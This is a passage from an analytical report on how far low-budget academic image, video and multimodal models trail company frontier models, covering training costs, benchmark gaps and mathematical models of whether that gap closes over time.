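GenEval scores and voter ratings put the older models in the same order. Going by that pattern, voters would probably rate Sehwag and colleagues' model around 500, close to the bottom. Janus-Pro is an exception, with the highest GenEval score in the table but a rank of 164th out of 165 among voters. GenEval tests whether a picture shows, for example, two red cups, but not whether it looks good.

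This matters for Argus-Unified, whose developers describe its pictures as competitive with Janus-Pro's. On the usual Elo scale, people would choose the leader's picture over Janus-Pro's about 98% of the time. SeFi-Image has a better reference point in Qwen-Image, rated 888, and the base version of Z-Image, rated 876. If voters agreed with the benchmarks, SeFi-Image would land in the lower middle of the table and lose to the leader about six times in seven.

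FID can miss differences that are obvious to the eye. Sehwag and colleagues trained one version of their model on real photographs only and another on real photographs plus generated images. The two versions had almost the same FID (12.72 and 12.66) and identical GenEval scores. But when GPT-4o compared the two versions' pictures on one set of prompts, it chose the second version 63% of the time and the first 21%. GPT-4o stood in for human judges, so this is weaker evidence than a vote by people.

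Arena (2026), another public ranking based on votes, supports the broad picture. On 29 November, it had the same leader and the same best open-weight model for artistic prompts. BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance that both interprets and generates images, came last of 88, so a company's resources evidently don't guarantee a good result with this design.

### Why video costs so much more

Video multiplies the number of patches, usually called tokens here. The Open-Sora Team (2025), in *Open-Sora 2.0*, trained a model that makes clips of about five seconds, or 129 frames. The compressor shrinks each clip by 8 in height and width and by about 4 in time, and the denoiser then groups the result into two-by-two patches. At 768 pixels square, this gives:

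48 × 48 × 33 = 76,032 tokens

A still picture of the same size has 2,304 tokens. At 256 pixels, the clip has only 8,448 tokens, a ninth as many as at the larger size, but training is 40 times faster because the computation for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens.

The team, at the company HPC-AI Tech, therefore taught the model motion at low resolution and raised the resolution only at the end.

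| Stage | Clips | H200 GPU-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video, 256 pixels | 70 million | 2,240 | $107,500 |
| Text and image to video, 256 pixels | 10 million | 384 | $18,400 |
| Text and image to video, 768 pixels | 5 million | 1,536 | $73,700 |

The total of $199,600 assumes $2 per GPU-hour and covers one complete run. It excludes data preparation, failed runs and the training of the parts the team started from. The denoiser began as Flux, an 11-billion-parameter image generator from Black Forest Labs, and the compressor came from Tencent's HunyuanVideo.

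Ten professional evaluators compared clips for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. Each model got one attempt per prompt. Open-Sora 2.0 beat each of its main rivals, including the commercial Runway Gen-3 Alpha and Luma Ray2, on at least two of three criteria: visual quality, adherence to the prompt and motion. It also came within 0.69 percentage points of OpenAI's original Sora on VBench, an automatic test suite. The human and automatic tests agree, but the Open-Sora team ran both. In Open-Sora 2.0's default set-up, Flux also draws the opening frame, so it deserves part of the credit for visual quality.

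A year later, Motif Technologies trained a 2-billion-parameter denoiser for a similar price, using fewer than 10 million clips and under 100,000 H200-hours (*Motif-Video 2B*, 2026). The model scored 83.76% on VBench, ahead of Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1, whose compressor it borrowed. At 720p, the video tokens so outnumbered the prompt's tokens that the model followed prompts less closely, a problem that largely doesn't arise with still images. Motif therefore added an attention step in which the video tokens attend only to the text.

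The next table places these budgets in the four tiers of compute. An H100 or H200 counts as two A100s, and the times for HobbyLM-Image and Argus-Unified are calculated from their prices.

| Model | Output | Cost of the main run | Time on eight A100s | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asuka-FM | images | under $55 | less than a day | One machine |
| HobbyLM-Image | images | $300 | about a day | One machine |
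| PRX, 24-hour run | images | $1,500 | 8 days | One machine |
| Sehwag and colleagues' model | images | $1,890 | 6.6 days | One machine |
| Argus-Unified | images and text | $2,000 | about 6 days | One machine |
| SeFi-Image 5B | images | about $230,000 | 1.8 years | Cluster |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | video | $199,600 | nearly 3 years | Cluster |
| Motif-Video 2B | video | up to $200,000 | up to nearly 3 years | Cluster |

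A cluster of 100 A100s could train Open-Sora 2.0 in 12 weeks, but few universities could devote that much computing to a single run. The survey *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026) also puts the cost of a commercial-grade model at roughly $200,000. Another survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), finds that research on training video models has mostly been limited to large, well-funded groups.

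Video also requires far more storage than images. At two bytes per number, the compressed versions of Sehwag and colleagues' 37 million images take up about 0.3 terabytes at 256 pixels. Storing Open-Sora's 70 million clips the same way would take about 76 terabytes, not counting the original footage.

Video footage may be harder to get than the disks to store it. Photoroom trained its 24-hour model on three public sets of generated images, but Motif combined public videos with videos it collected from the web. A university that collects web videos has to deal with copyright. Even where the law lets it train on them for research, it may not be allowed to share them with other groups.

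### What a university can do with video

One machine can still train a small video model from scratch. *Moving Alphabet* (2026) describes an 800-million-parameter model that took about two days to train on eight A100s. It generates two-second clips, each with 17 frames at 256 pixels and just 1,280 tokens. This is enough to study how training data affects a model, which was the purpose, but its clips are far below commercial quality.

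Companies hold all the top places in the video rankings. In June 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 were tied at 1,211 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, while the best open-weight model scored 976. By August, an open-weight model, MiniMax H3, had 1,184 on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, close to Seedance 2.0's 1,191. The six models in the November list, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, all come from companies. Open-Sora 2.0 and Motif-Video 2B make silent clips, so the rankings for video with sound could not include them.

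Universities can afford to adapt strong open-weight models. *GRACE* (2026) fitted a pretrained video model with a more efficient compressor in 38.5 H200 GPU-days, about five days on eight GPUs, and matched the original's quality. A denoiser trained from scratch for the same number of steps fell far behind. *Adversarial Gradient Forcing for Robust Few-Step Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) reports that further training a model that generates video piece by piece took 364 GPU-hours, or under two days on eight H20s.

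Adaptation can also fail. The Open-Sora Team tried to move its own model to a new compressor using 160 GPUs, but the videos came out blurry and the team ran out of compute before training converged.

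## How far are low-budget models from the frontier today?

Low-budget models read a scanned page almost as well as the leading models, but they score about 50 points lower on hard exam questions with images. Few tests allow a direct comparison, because small projects still report older benchmarks that frontier developers have mostly dropped, and almost nobody runs small models on the newest ones.

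### Scores on the same tests

The best shared test is MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, an exam-style test covering 30 subjects. The 8-billion-parameter *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* scored 37.4 on the standard version and 25.2 when the question was part of the image. In Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both scored 89. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* omits MMMU-Pro, but the previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 90.6 in Vals AI's *MMMU Pro*, which uses an easier format.

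The table below adds MATH-Vision, a set of math problems with figures. The MMMU score for Qwen 3.5 comes from its developer, Alibaba, as listed by AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. Dashes mark missing scores.

| Model | Type | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MATH-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | low-budget, 2025 | 55.4 | 37.4 | 25.6 |
| Molmo2-8B | low-budget, 2026 | 53.0 | – | – |
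| Gemma 4 E4B | open-weight, similar size | – | 52.6 | 59.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | open-weight | – | 76.9 | 85.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | open-weight | 85.0 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | – | 88.2 (four options) | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | – | 90.6 (four options) | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | closed | – | 89 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | – | 89 | – |

These scores come from different set-ups, most of which favour the larger models. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's developers tested it with the default prompts of a public testing program, before training it to reason at length. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Max" effort setting and Gemini 4 Carbon at "Medium". Reasoning before answering can make a large difference. It added 12 points to the MMMU score of Apertus 8B, the Swiss public model.

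Vals AI also gave models four possible answers per question instead of the usual ten, which makes guessing more rewarding. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest from n options, then:

score = k + (1 − k) / n

LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's score of 37.4% with ten options implies that it can answer about 30% of the questions, assuming it picks at random on the rest. With four options, it would score about 48%, which is about 43 points below Fable 5.1.

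The formula is crude because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and it doesn't account for every difference between test set-ups. GPT-5.4 scored 87.5 in Vals AI's test, but the developer-reported score on LLM Stats, another site that collects scores, is 81.2. Guessing explains less than half of that 6.3-point difference, though the difference is still small compared with a gap of more than 40 points.

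Low-budget models compete best with company models of the same size, but they have fallen behind even those on reasoning. Google's Gemma 4 E4B leads LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 by 15 points on MMMU-Pro and by 34 on MATH-Vision, though part of that lead probably comes from Gemma's reasoning mode. The near-ties in the earlier comparisons were mostly on general image understanding, and several of the rival models were older.

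On exam questions, low-budget models trail the best open-weight models of any size by nearly as much as they trail the closed frontier. Those open-weight models score about 30 points higher than low-budget ones on MMMU. In Vals AI's ranking on this kind of test, the closed model Fable 5.1 leads the open-weight Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by only 2.5 points, and chance alone can move each score by about one point.

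### How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

A gap of 2.5 points near the top of a test may still represent months of progress. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long ago the best closed model reached the level of today's best open-weight model. From January to late May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 index points.

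Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, for example, on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5. Going by these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the day it came out. The lag would then grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appeared. Epoch AI repeated this calculation for each day of the period and averaged the results.

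Epoch AI's headline estimate is that open-weight models lag closed models by an average of four months. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. Under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag was six months.

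The longer figure fits better with the gap in points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, it gains 8 points in about seven months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points. Those figures were averages over almost three years, while the newer estimate covers five months, so comparing them provides only weak evidence of a trend.

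Epoch AI gives two reasons why its method may understate the lag. One is that it can only rank models with enough public benchmark results, and companies don't always release their best models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a recent case in which Anthropic considered a new model too dangerous for general use and gave only a handful of organisations access to it. Less than three months later, in June 2026, it released a public version, Fable 5, with added safeguards. Dating this level of capability from the public release would place it almost three months too late and make open-weight developers look that much closer to the frontier.

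The other reason is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see. One way to measure the gap is to count the months between the first closed model reaching a given score on a benchmark and the first open-weight model reaching it. About 110 such measurements on 17 benchmarks put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests in 2026, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

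That difference probably arises because developers tune their models to public tests, or because test questions leak into training data. Hosting problems may also contribute. To keep their questions secret, people who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Most of these benchmarks test mathematics, coding or text reasoning, so the lag in image understanding could be different.

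Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises one good visual test of the lag. The September 2026 study measured how well models reason about IKEA furniture from 60 photographs of three partly assembled pieces. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

If progress was steady, the best score rose by about 5 points a month, so a seven-month lag would mean a gap of about 36 points. Even a lag of a few months can therefore mean a large difference in what the models can do. The test is small, though, so if each photograph counts equally, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, or two months of progress.

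### Why the open-weight lag is not an academic lag

These lags, which range from four to ten months, are for open-weight models built by companies, which are far larger than anything a university group could train. Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.5 model has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. Kimi K2, the first model in the line that includes Kimi K3, has about a trillion parameters. Inkling, another open-weight model in Vals AI's ranking, comes from the American company Thinking Machines.

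Kimi K2.5 scored 84.3 in Vals AI's test, and Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than 1,100 times what LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's developers used for mid-training. A machine with eight A100s would need over 180 years to match Kimi K2.5's training compute. It also couldn't hold a model of Kimi K2's size in the usual format, because a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes and eight A100s have at most 0.64 terabytes of memory.

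A national supercomputer with 10,000 H100s could perform the same number of operations in roughly two and a half to four weeks, depending on how much of the H100's higher peak speed it achieves in practice. But the same amount of compute doesn't guarantee a similar result. By the usual rule, training the larger Apertus model took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Kimi K2.5, and it scored only 44.2 on MMMU. Moonshot evidently had other advantages, probably including better data, more reinforcement learning and experience building earlier models.

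The gap in scores between LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and Kimi K2.5 is far larger than one would expect from their difference in compute. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's lifetime compute, most of it inherited from Alibaba, is nearly a third of Kimi K2.5's. Alibaba used its share to train a small text-only model, while Moonshot used its compute to train a much larger model.

No standard index tracks how far academic models lag behind the frontier, but Vals AI's results allow a rough estimate. With four answer options per question, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 would have scored about 48, the same as Meta's largest Llama 3.2 Vision model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from July 2024, scored 56.6. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 came out in September 2025, so it was at least 14 months behind the closed frontier, and probably more, because GPT-4o mini was never OpenAI's best model. Molmo2-8B did slightly worse than LLaVA-OneVision-1.5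 on MMMU, so the lag on exam questions may now exceed two years.

The estimate applies to groups that start from a text-only backbone and teach it to use images. A university group can avoid most of the lag by downloading a model that a company has already trained on images. Alibaba reports an MMMU score of 82.3 for Qwen 3.5 27B, which can run on one eight-GPU machine. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

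### How benchmarks distort the distance

A test stops distinguishing between strong models once most of them get nearly everything right. In September 2026, Vals AI stopped running MMMU Pro on new models for this reason. The top 15 models in its final ranking are within about 3 points of each other, and the leaders slightly exceed the best human experts' score on the original MMMU. On MMMU, Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 beats the 27-billion-parameter version by only 2.7 points.

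Harder tests reveal large differences between models that look equal on MMMU-Pro. One such test, Chartography, from the data company Surge AI, uses specialised charts such as the survival curves in medical trials. Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 89 or 90 when Vals AI tested them on MMMU-Pro. On Chartography they scored 46.2 and 45.0, while the newer Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6. Someone who followed only MMMU-Pro would have missed most of that progress and concluded that low-budget models were no further behind than before.

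Models can answer some questions on older visual benchmarks without looking at the image, because the text gives the answer away or common knowledge is enough. MMMU-Pro removes the MMMU questions that text-only models could answer and increases the answer options from four to ten. Models score roughly 17 to 27 points lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU, according to LLM Stats.

Moving from MMMU to MMMU-Pro lowers the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 scored 18 points lower on the standard ten-option MMMU-Pro than on MMMU. GPT-5 scored 84.2 on MMMU by OpenAI's figures and 81.5 on Vals AI's four-option MMMU-Pro, which converts to about 78 with ten options, a drop of 6 points. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 29 points to about 40. MMMU had understated the gap by about a quarter because the smaller model could answer some questions from the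 text alone or by guessing.

Leaked test questions can make a gap look smaller in the same way. The best recent measure of this is the difference between results on public and private benchmarks, though it also includes the effect of ordinary tuning. If leaks and tuning explained the whole difference, public benchmarks would understate the open-weight lag by about four months. Low-budget models may also be affected, because they train on large public collections of questions and answers, some of which may overlap with the tests. They also inherit the effects of any test questions in the backbone's undisclosed training data.

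Easy tests can also make a small improvement look important. Seven of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's 18 wins over Qwen2.5-VL-7B were by one point or less. On the document test DocVQA, it won by 95.0 to 94.9. In a tally of wins, that 0.1-point lead counts as much as its 5.2-point lead on MMStar, which uses questions that can't be answered without the image.

Faulty tests can also exaggerate a gap. In Vals AI's ranking, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.8, less than a model would get by guessing, while Qwen 3.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family, scored 81.9. Something must have gone wrong in the Plus run. Perhaps the model ran out of space before it gave an answer, or the software failed to recognise its answers. If such an error can affect a large company's model in a careful public ranking, a low score for a little-known university model is worth checking too.

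### Where is the distance largest and smallest?

Low-budget models come closest to the frontier when the answer is visible in the image and takes little reasoning to find. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 scores 95.0 on DocVQA, so a better model could gain at most 5 points. It also scores high on AI2D's science diagrams and ChartQA's simple charts.

Frontier models are not always the best at reading text in images. In tests by the computer-vision company Roboflow, GPT-6 Astra ranked 11th of 58 entries on this task, though Roboflow ran it only once and at low effort. A small model can even lead on spatial perception, as Ai2's Molmo 3 did on most of the abilities Ai2 chose to test.

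Low-budget models are not this close to the frontier on difficult documents. The questions in GDP.pdf are about long professional documents, and a model can answer them only by combining information from different places. In June 2026, Fable 5 scored 29.8% on it and Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.7%, according to the developer site Agentpedia. A model that reads single pages almost perfectly could still do very badly on it. Similarly, a model's score on the simple chart questions in ChartQA is a poor guide to its performance on Chartography.

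The largest measured gap is in mathematics with figures. Even Gemma 4 31B, which is not a frontier model, scores 60 points higher than LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 on MATH-Vision. These problems take several steps, so small differences in reliability add up. If a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will succeed 82% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed only 35% of the time.

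Frontier models have the same weakness on harder tasks. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) tested three of them on spatial tasks at three levels of difficulty and used a program or simulator to check the results. All three became less accurate at each higher level. A low-budget model that already struggles with single diagrams would probably lose accuracy much faster.

Operating a computer also takes many steps, each of which depends on reading small items on a crowded screen. On part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of this ability, Anthropic lists 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra, each at its highest available effort. None of the 27 benchmarks that LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's developers used includes such a task. Ai2's MolmoWeb models do operate websites, but that is only part of what OSWorld tests. The gap is probably wide, because success depends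 on high-resolution images and extensive reinforcement learning, which small projects cut back on to save compute.

Long video may be another large gap, though there is less evidence for it. Molmo2 performs about as well as Qwen3-VL-8B on longer videos, but both are small models, so the comparison doesn't show how far Molmo2 is from the frontier. Molmo2 is usually trained on at most 128 frames per video. For an hour-long video, that is about one frame every 28 seconds, so the model could miss anything that happens in between.

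Frontier models have also done poorly on video. *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell from a furniture assembly video which parts connect, in what order, and which part is which as the camera moves. People answered more than 94% of the questions correctly, while the best of about two dozen AI systems got around 41%, according to 101.5 The Fox's *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*. The systems included GPT-5, which is now well behind the frontier. Given how quickly scores rose on Epoch AI's furniture photographs, the newest models would probably do much better on the videos too.

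## Does the gap between small budgets and the frontier close over time?

On tasks with a natural ceiling, such as reading a scanned page, a fixed budget should eventually pay for a model almost as good as the best one. Low-budget models have nearly reached that point on single documents. On tasks that can keep getting longer or harder, frontier models will probably stay ahead for as long as their developers can keep raising their spending. Both predictions come from simple mathematical models, and the data for testing them are limited and mostly about text.

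### Cheaper training helps both sides

Training gets cheaper for two reasons. Chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same result. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two in one formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, so the cost of reaching a given level of performance can fall very fast. Training a model to classify ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

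Falling training costs have two effects. A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more groups can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, and this applies to large budgets too (the performance effect). If training costs fall tenfold, a university with $10,000 gets what $100,000 used to buy, and a company with $100 million gets what $1 billion used to buy. Both have better models than before, but the company is still ahead. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect capabilities to spread while the largest investors keep discovering new ones first.

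The exception is tasks where performance has a ceiling. Once the leaders reach it, only the others can still improve, so the gap closes. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left almost no room for bigger budgets to improve them. A ceiling can also be practical, since an app that responds to a fixed list of voice commands gains nothing from a model that recognises rare words better.

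Even then, a tiny lead can be worth a lot when models compete directly, as in financial trading, where a slightly faster system takes the profit. Leaders may also keep their customers after losing their technical lead, for example because they have built their models into products people already use.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone's spending stays constant. They then drop that assumption because large companies have raised their spending much faster than anyone else, which widens the lead. Their model has no numbers for the curves, so it can't show whether rising investment or diminishing returns has the larger effect in the long run.

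### A model in which the gap shrinks

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, put numbers on the same idea. A "meek" model is one that a developer trains on a small, fixed budget. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with a frontier model whose budget grows every year, and measure both by loss, the average error a language model makes when it predicts the next token. They take the relation between loss and training compute from earlier experiments on scaling:

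L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute removes, so only the first term, the reducible loss, can fall.

Three factors increase C each year. Hardware gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar. Better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Frontier developers also multiply their spending by 3.57. The small-budget model gets only the first two, so its effective compute grows by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year, while the frontier's grows by about 14 times. If both start with compute C₀, the gap in loss after t years is:

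gap = 1070 × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)

The gap is largest when both losses are falling at the same speed. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 0.658 / 0.197 ≈ 3.3 years

The table works through the case of a $1,000 budget, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP at the start.

| Years | Frontier's spending advantage | Loss of the $1,000 model | Loss of the frontier model | Gap |
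|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70-fold | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000-fold | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110-billion-fold | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The gap shrinks after the peak because the frontier model has less reducible loss left to remove. It cuts its reducible loss by about a third every year, while the small-budget model cuts its own by about a fifth. But after 3.3 years the frontier model has only 0.22 left and the small-budget model has 0.42. A fifth of 0.42 is more than a third of 0.22, so from then on the small-budget model's loss falls by more each year.

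Gundlach and colleagues also express the gap in loss as the amount of text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. By their formula, the observer needs 13 tokens at the peak, about 30 after ten years, and about 220 after twenty. The observer would need less text if it were on a specialised subject.

In this model, the gap in loss peaks a set number of years after a budget was last enough to train a frontier model, regardless of the budget's size. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, close to the estimated $45,000 for Molmo2. If the model is right, the gap for budgets of that size peaked around 2022 and has been shrinking since. But the date depends heavily on the exponent. With an older scaling study's value of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

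The last row of the table is also impossible, since the frontier run would cost about $110 trillion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts current frontier runs at about $500 million and the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. If the cost grew from $500 million by 3.57 times a year, a single run would cost more than the annual output of the world economy within ten years. Investment growth therefore has to slow eventually. Gundlach and colleagues tried a version in which it slows or stops after five years, and the gap in loss hardly changed, because by then extra spending reduced loss very little.

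The small-budget model can fall further behind the frontier in months, the measure Epoch AI uses for open-weight models, even as the gap in loss shrinks. At these growth rates, it takes nearly two years to make the progress that the frontier makes in one. After ten years it would match the frontier model of almost five years earlier, and its lag would keep growing by about half a year every year.

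The evidence on training budgets is inconclusive, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. Developers rarely publish their budgets, so the group had to use parameter counts as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap between small models and the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, looked constant or growing. For models with 7 billion parameters, which they count as state of the art in 2023, their formula predicts that the gap will peak around 2027. A gap that was still growing in 2025 is therefore consistent with their theory, but also with one in which the gap never closes.

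They found clearer convergence among people who only run models. The scores available to users who pay between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens have steadily approached the best available score. Their model predicts this too, because the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen at least ninefold a year. But these users run models that someone else trained, so this is weak evidence about what a small group can train.

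For low-budget multimodal projects, the distance from the frontier depends on company decisions as well as on the growth rates in the formula. The formula assumes that a group pays for all its training, but more than 99% of the lifetime compute of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 came from training that Alibaba and others had already done. A project like that improves whenever a company releases a better backbone.

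### Tasks with and without a ceiling

Loss has a floor, so any two models that keep improving must end up with similar losses. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which has some of the same authors, shows that whether the gap closes on other measures depends on how the measure grows with compute.

The proof covers measures that rise smoothly with compute, or at least never fall. If such a measure has an upper bound, as a test score out of 100 does, a small-budget model and a frontier model always converge on it, even if the frontier's compute grows exponentially faster. Without an upper bound, the two models converge only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The proof also assumes a mild condition, that the measure's slope against log log C eventually settles into either rising or falling.

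The double logarithm arises because both compute budgets grow exponentially. After many years, the logarithm of the frontier's compute is about t × ln 14 and that of the small budget's is about t × ln 3.92, so their ratio stays at 1.93. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, ln 1.93 = 0.66, so a measure that grows exactly like log log C keeps a fixed gap. Any measure that grows faster also keeps a gap, often a widening one.

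Log log C grows so slowly that a millionfold increase in compute, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP, raises it by only 7%. Most unbounded measures in use grow faster than that, so they favour the frontier.

The difficulty is that the same ability can be measured by accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%, or by how many times a model has cut its errors tenfold, which has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a model's error rate, once small, falls roughly in proportion to its reducible loss. Halving the error then takes about 90 times as much compute.

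In this hypothetical example, two models each start with a 20% error rate when reading one value from a chart. Errors fall with compute at the same rate as in the loss law, and compute grows as before. The table also shows how the models would do on a computer task in which each step has this error rate and any mistake causes the task to fail.

| | After 3.3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
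|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one chart, small budget | 90.1% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy on one chart, frontier | 94.9% | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| Gap in accuracy | 4.8 points | 2.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Gap in error rate, in powers of ten | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Success on a 100-step task, small budget | 0% | 9% | 75% |
| Success on a 100-step task, frontier | 0.5% | 72% | 99% |
| Longest task with a 50% chance of success, small budget | 7 steps | 28 steps | 239 steps |
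| Longest task with a 50% chance of success, frontier | 13 steps | 207 steps | about 12,400 steps |

The accuracy gap between the two models narrows, but the ratio of their error rates grows. After ten years, the small-budget model misreads one chart in 42 and the frontier model one in 300. A student who looks up a few figures and checks them would barely notice the difference. An insurer that processes a million charts without checking them would get about 24,000 errors from the small-budget model and 3,300 from the frontier model, and might pay a lot to avoid the extra errors.

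On the computer task, the gap is far larger and comes later. It is negligible at first because neither model can finish 100 steps, reaches 63 points after ten years, and falls to about 25 after twenty. Small budgets eventually catch up on a task of fixed length because the score has a ceiling. But there is no ceiling on the length of the longest task a model can handle, and the frontier's advantage on that measure grows from twofold to more than fiftyfold.

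The models in this example are invented, and the steps of a real task are not independent, since an agent can notice a mistake and undo it. Still, the example fits current results, where the gap is small on single pages and seems wide on tasks with many steps.

Fogelson and colleagues found the same split in a rough projection for software tasks. They used the trend reported by METR, which measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete take a human, and assumed that a small-budget model follows the frontier's path at about 55% of the speed. By their formulas, in early 2033 the small-budget model would complete 92% of four-hour tasks and the frontier model 99.9%. But the small-budget model would complete half of the tasks that take a human about 67 hours, while the frontier model would complete half of those that take about 14,000 hours. They call these stylised estimates and don't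 offer them as a forecast.

Chess can be measured in both ways. Engines keep getting stronger relative to each other as they get more compute. But an engine on a cheap phone has long been able to beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans doesn't need a stronger one. The framework doesn't work for direct competition, because the prize may go to whichever model is best on the day, however small its lead.

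For visual models, whether the gap closes depends on the task. Reading a timetable, checking whether a form is signed and describing a photograph for a blind user can only be done so well, and a model built on a small budget can come close to that limit. Performance probably won't level off for a long time on tasks like operating a computer for a week, or working through a thousand-page file where one misread table spoils the conclusion.

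### Do better algorithms help small runs as much as large ones?

The meek-models calculation depends most on the assumption that better algorithms provide a multiplier of 2.8 a year equally to a $1,000 run and a $500 million run. If algorithms help large runs more, what a small budget can achieve grows more slowly than the formula implies.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with small language models. They tried to find the sources of an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They reversed individual innovations in a modern model, such as its normalisation method and its optimiser, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations had reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped, so the measured total was a factor of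 7.9 rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

They then trained two designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters: the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the LSTM, the standard design before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The difference between a modern transformer and one without the later improvements stayed about the same at every size.

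A second change also helped large runs more than small ones. Until 2022, many developers followed scaling rules that made models too large for the amount of training data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that parameters and data should grow together, which saves more compute as runs get larger.

The table gives the estimated gains for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of a notable model in 2023.

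| Change | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they could account for | about 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on size account for 88% of the total. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained compared with the earlier estimate, and better training data could account for some of it. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement hardware would deliver over ten years.

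This is less bad for university groups than it looks, because they work at a much larger scale than "small" means here. Eight A100s perform 10¹⁶ operations in about ten seconds and 2.6 × 10²¹ in a month, which is a fifth of the compute at which the 3,360-fold gain applies. Interpolating between the two estimates gives a gain of about 1,900-fold for a month on one machine, so academic groups have received most of the benefit of past progress. Future changes that help only at 10²⁴ FLOP or above are a greater risk to them. They would also struggle to discover such changes, since an idea that matters at scale may look useless in a small experiment.

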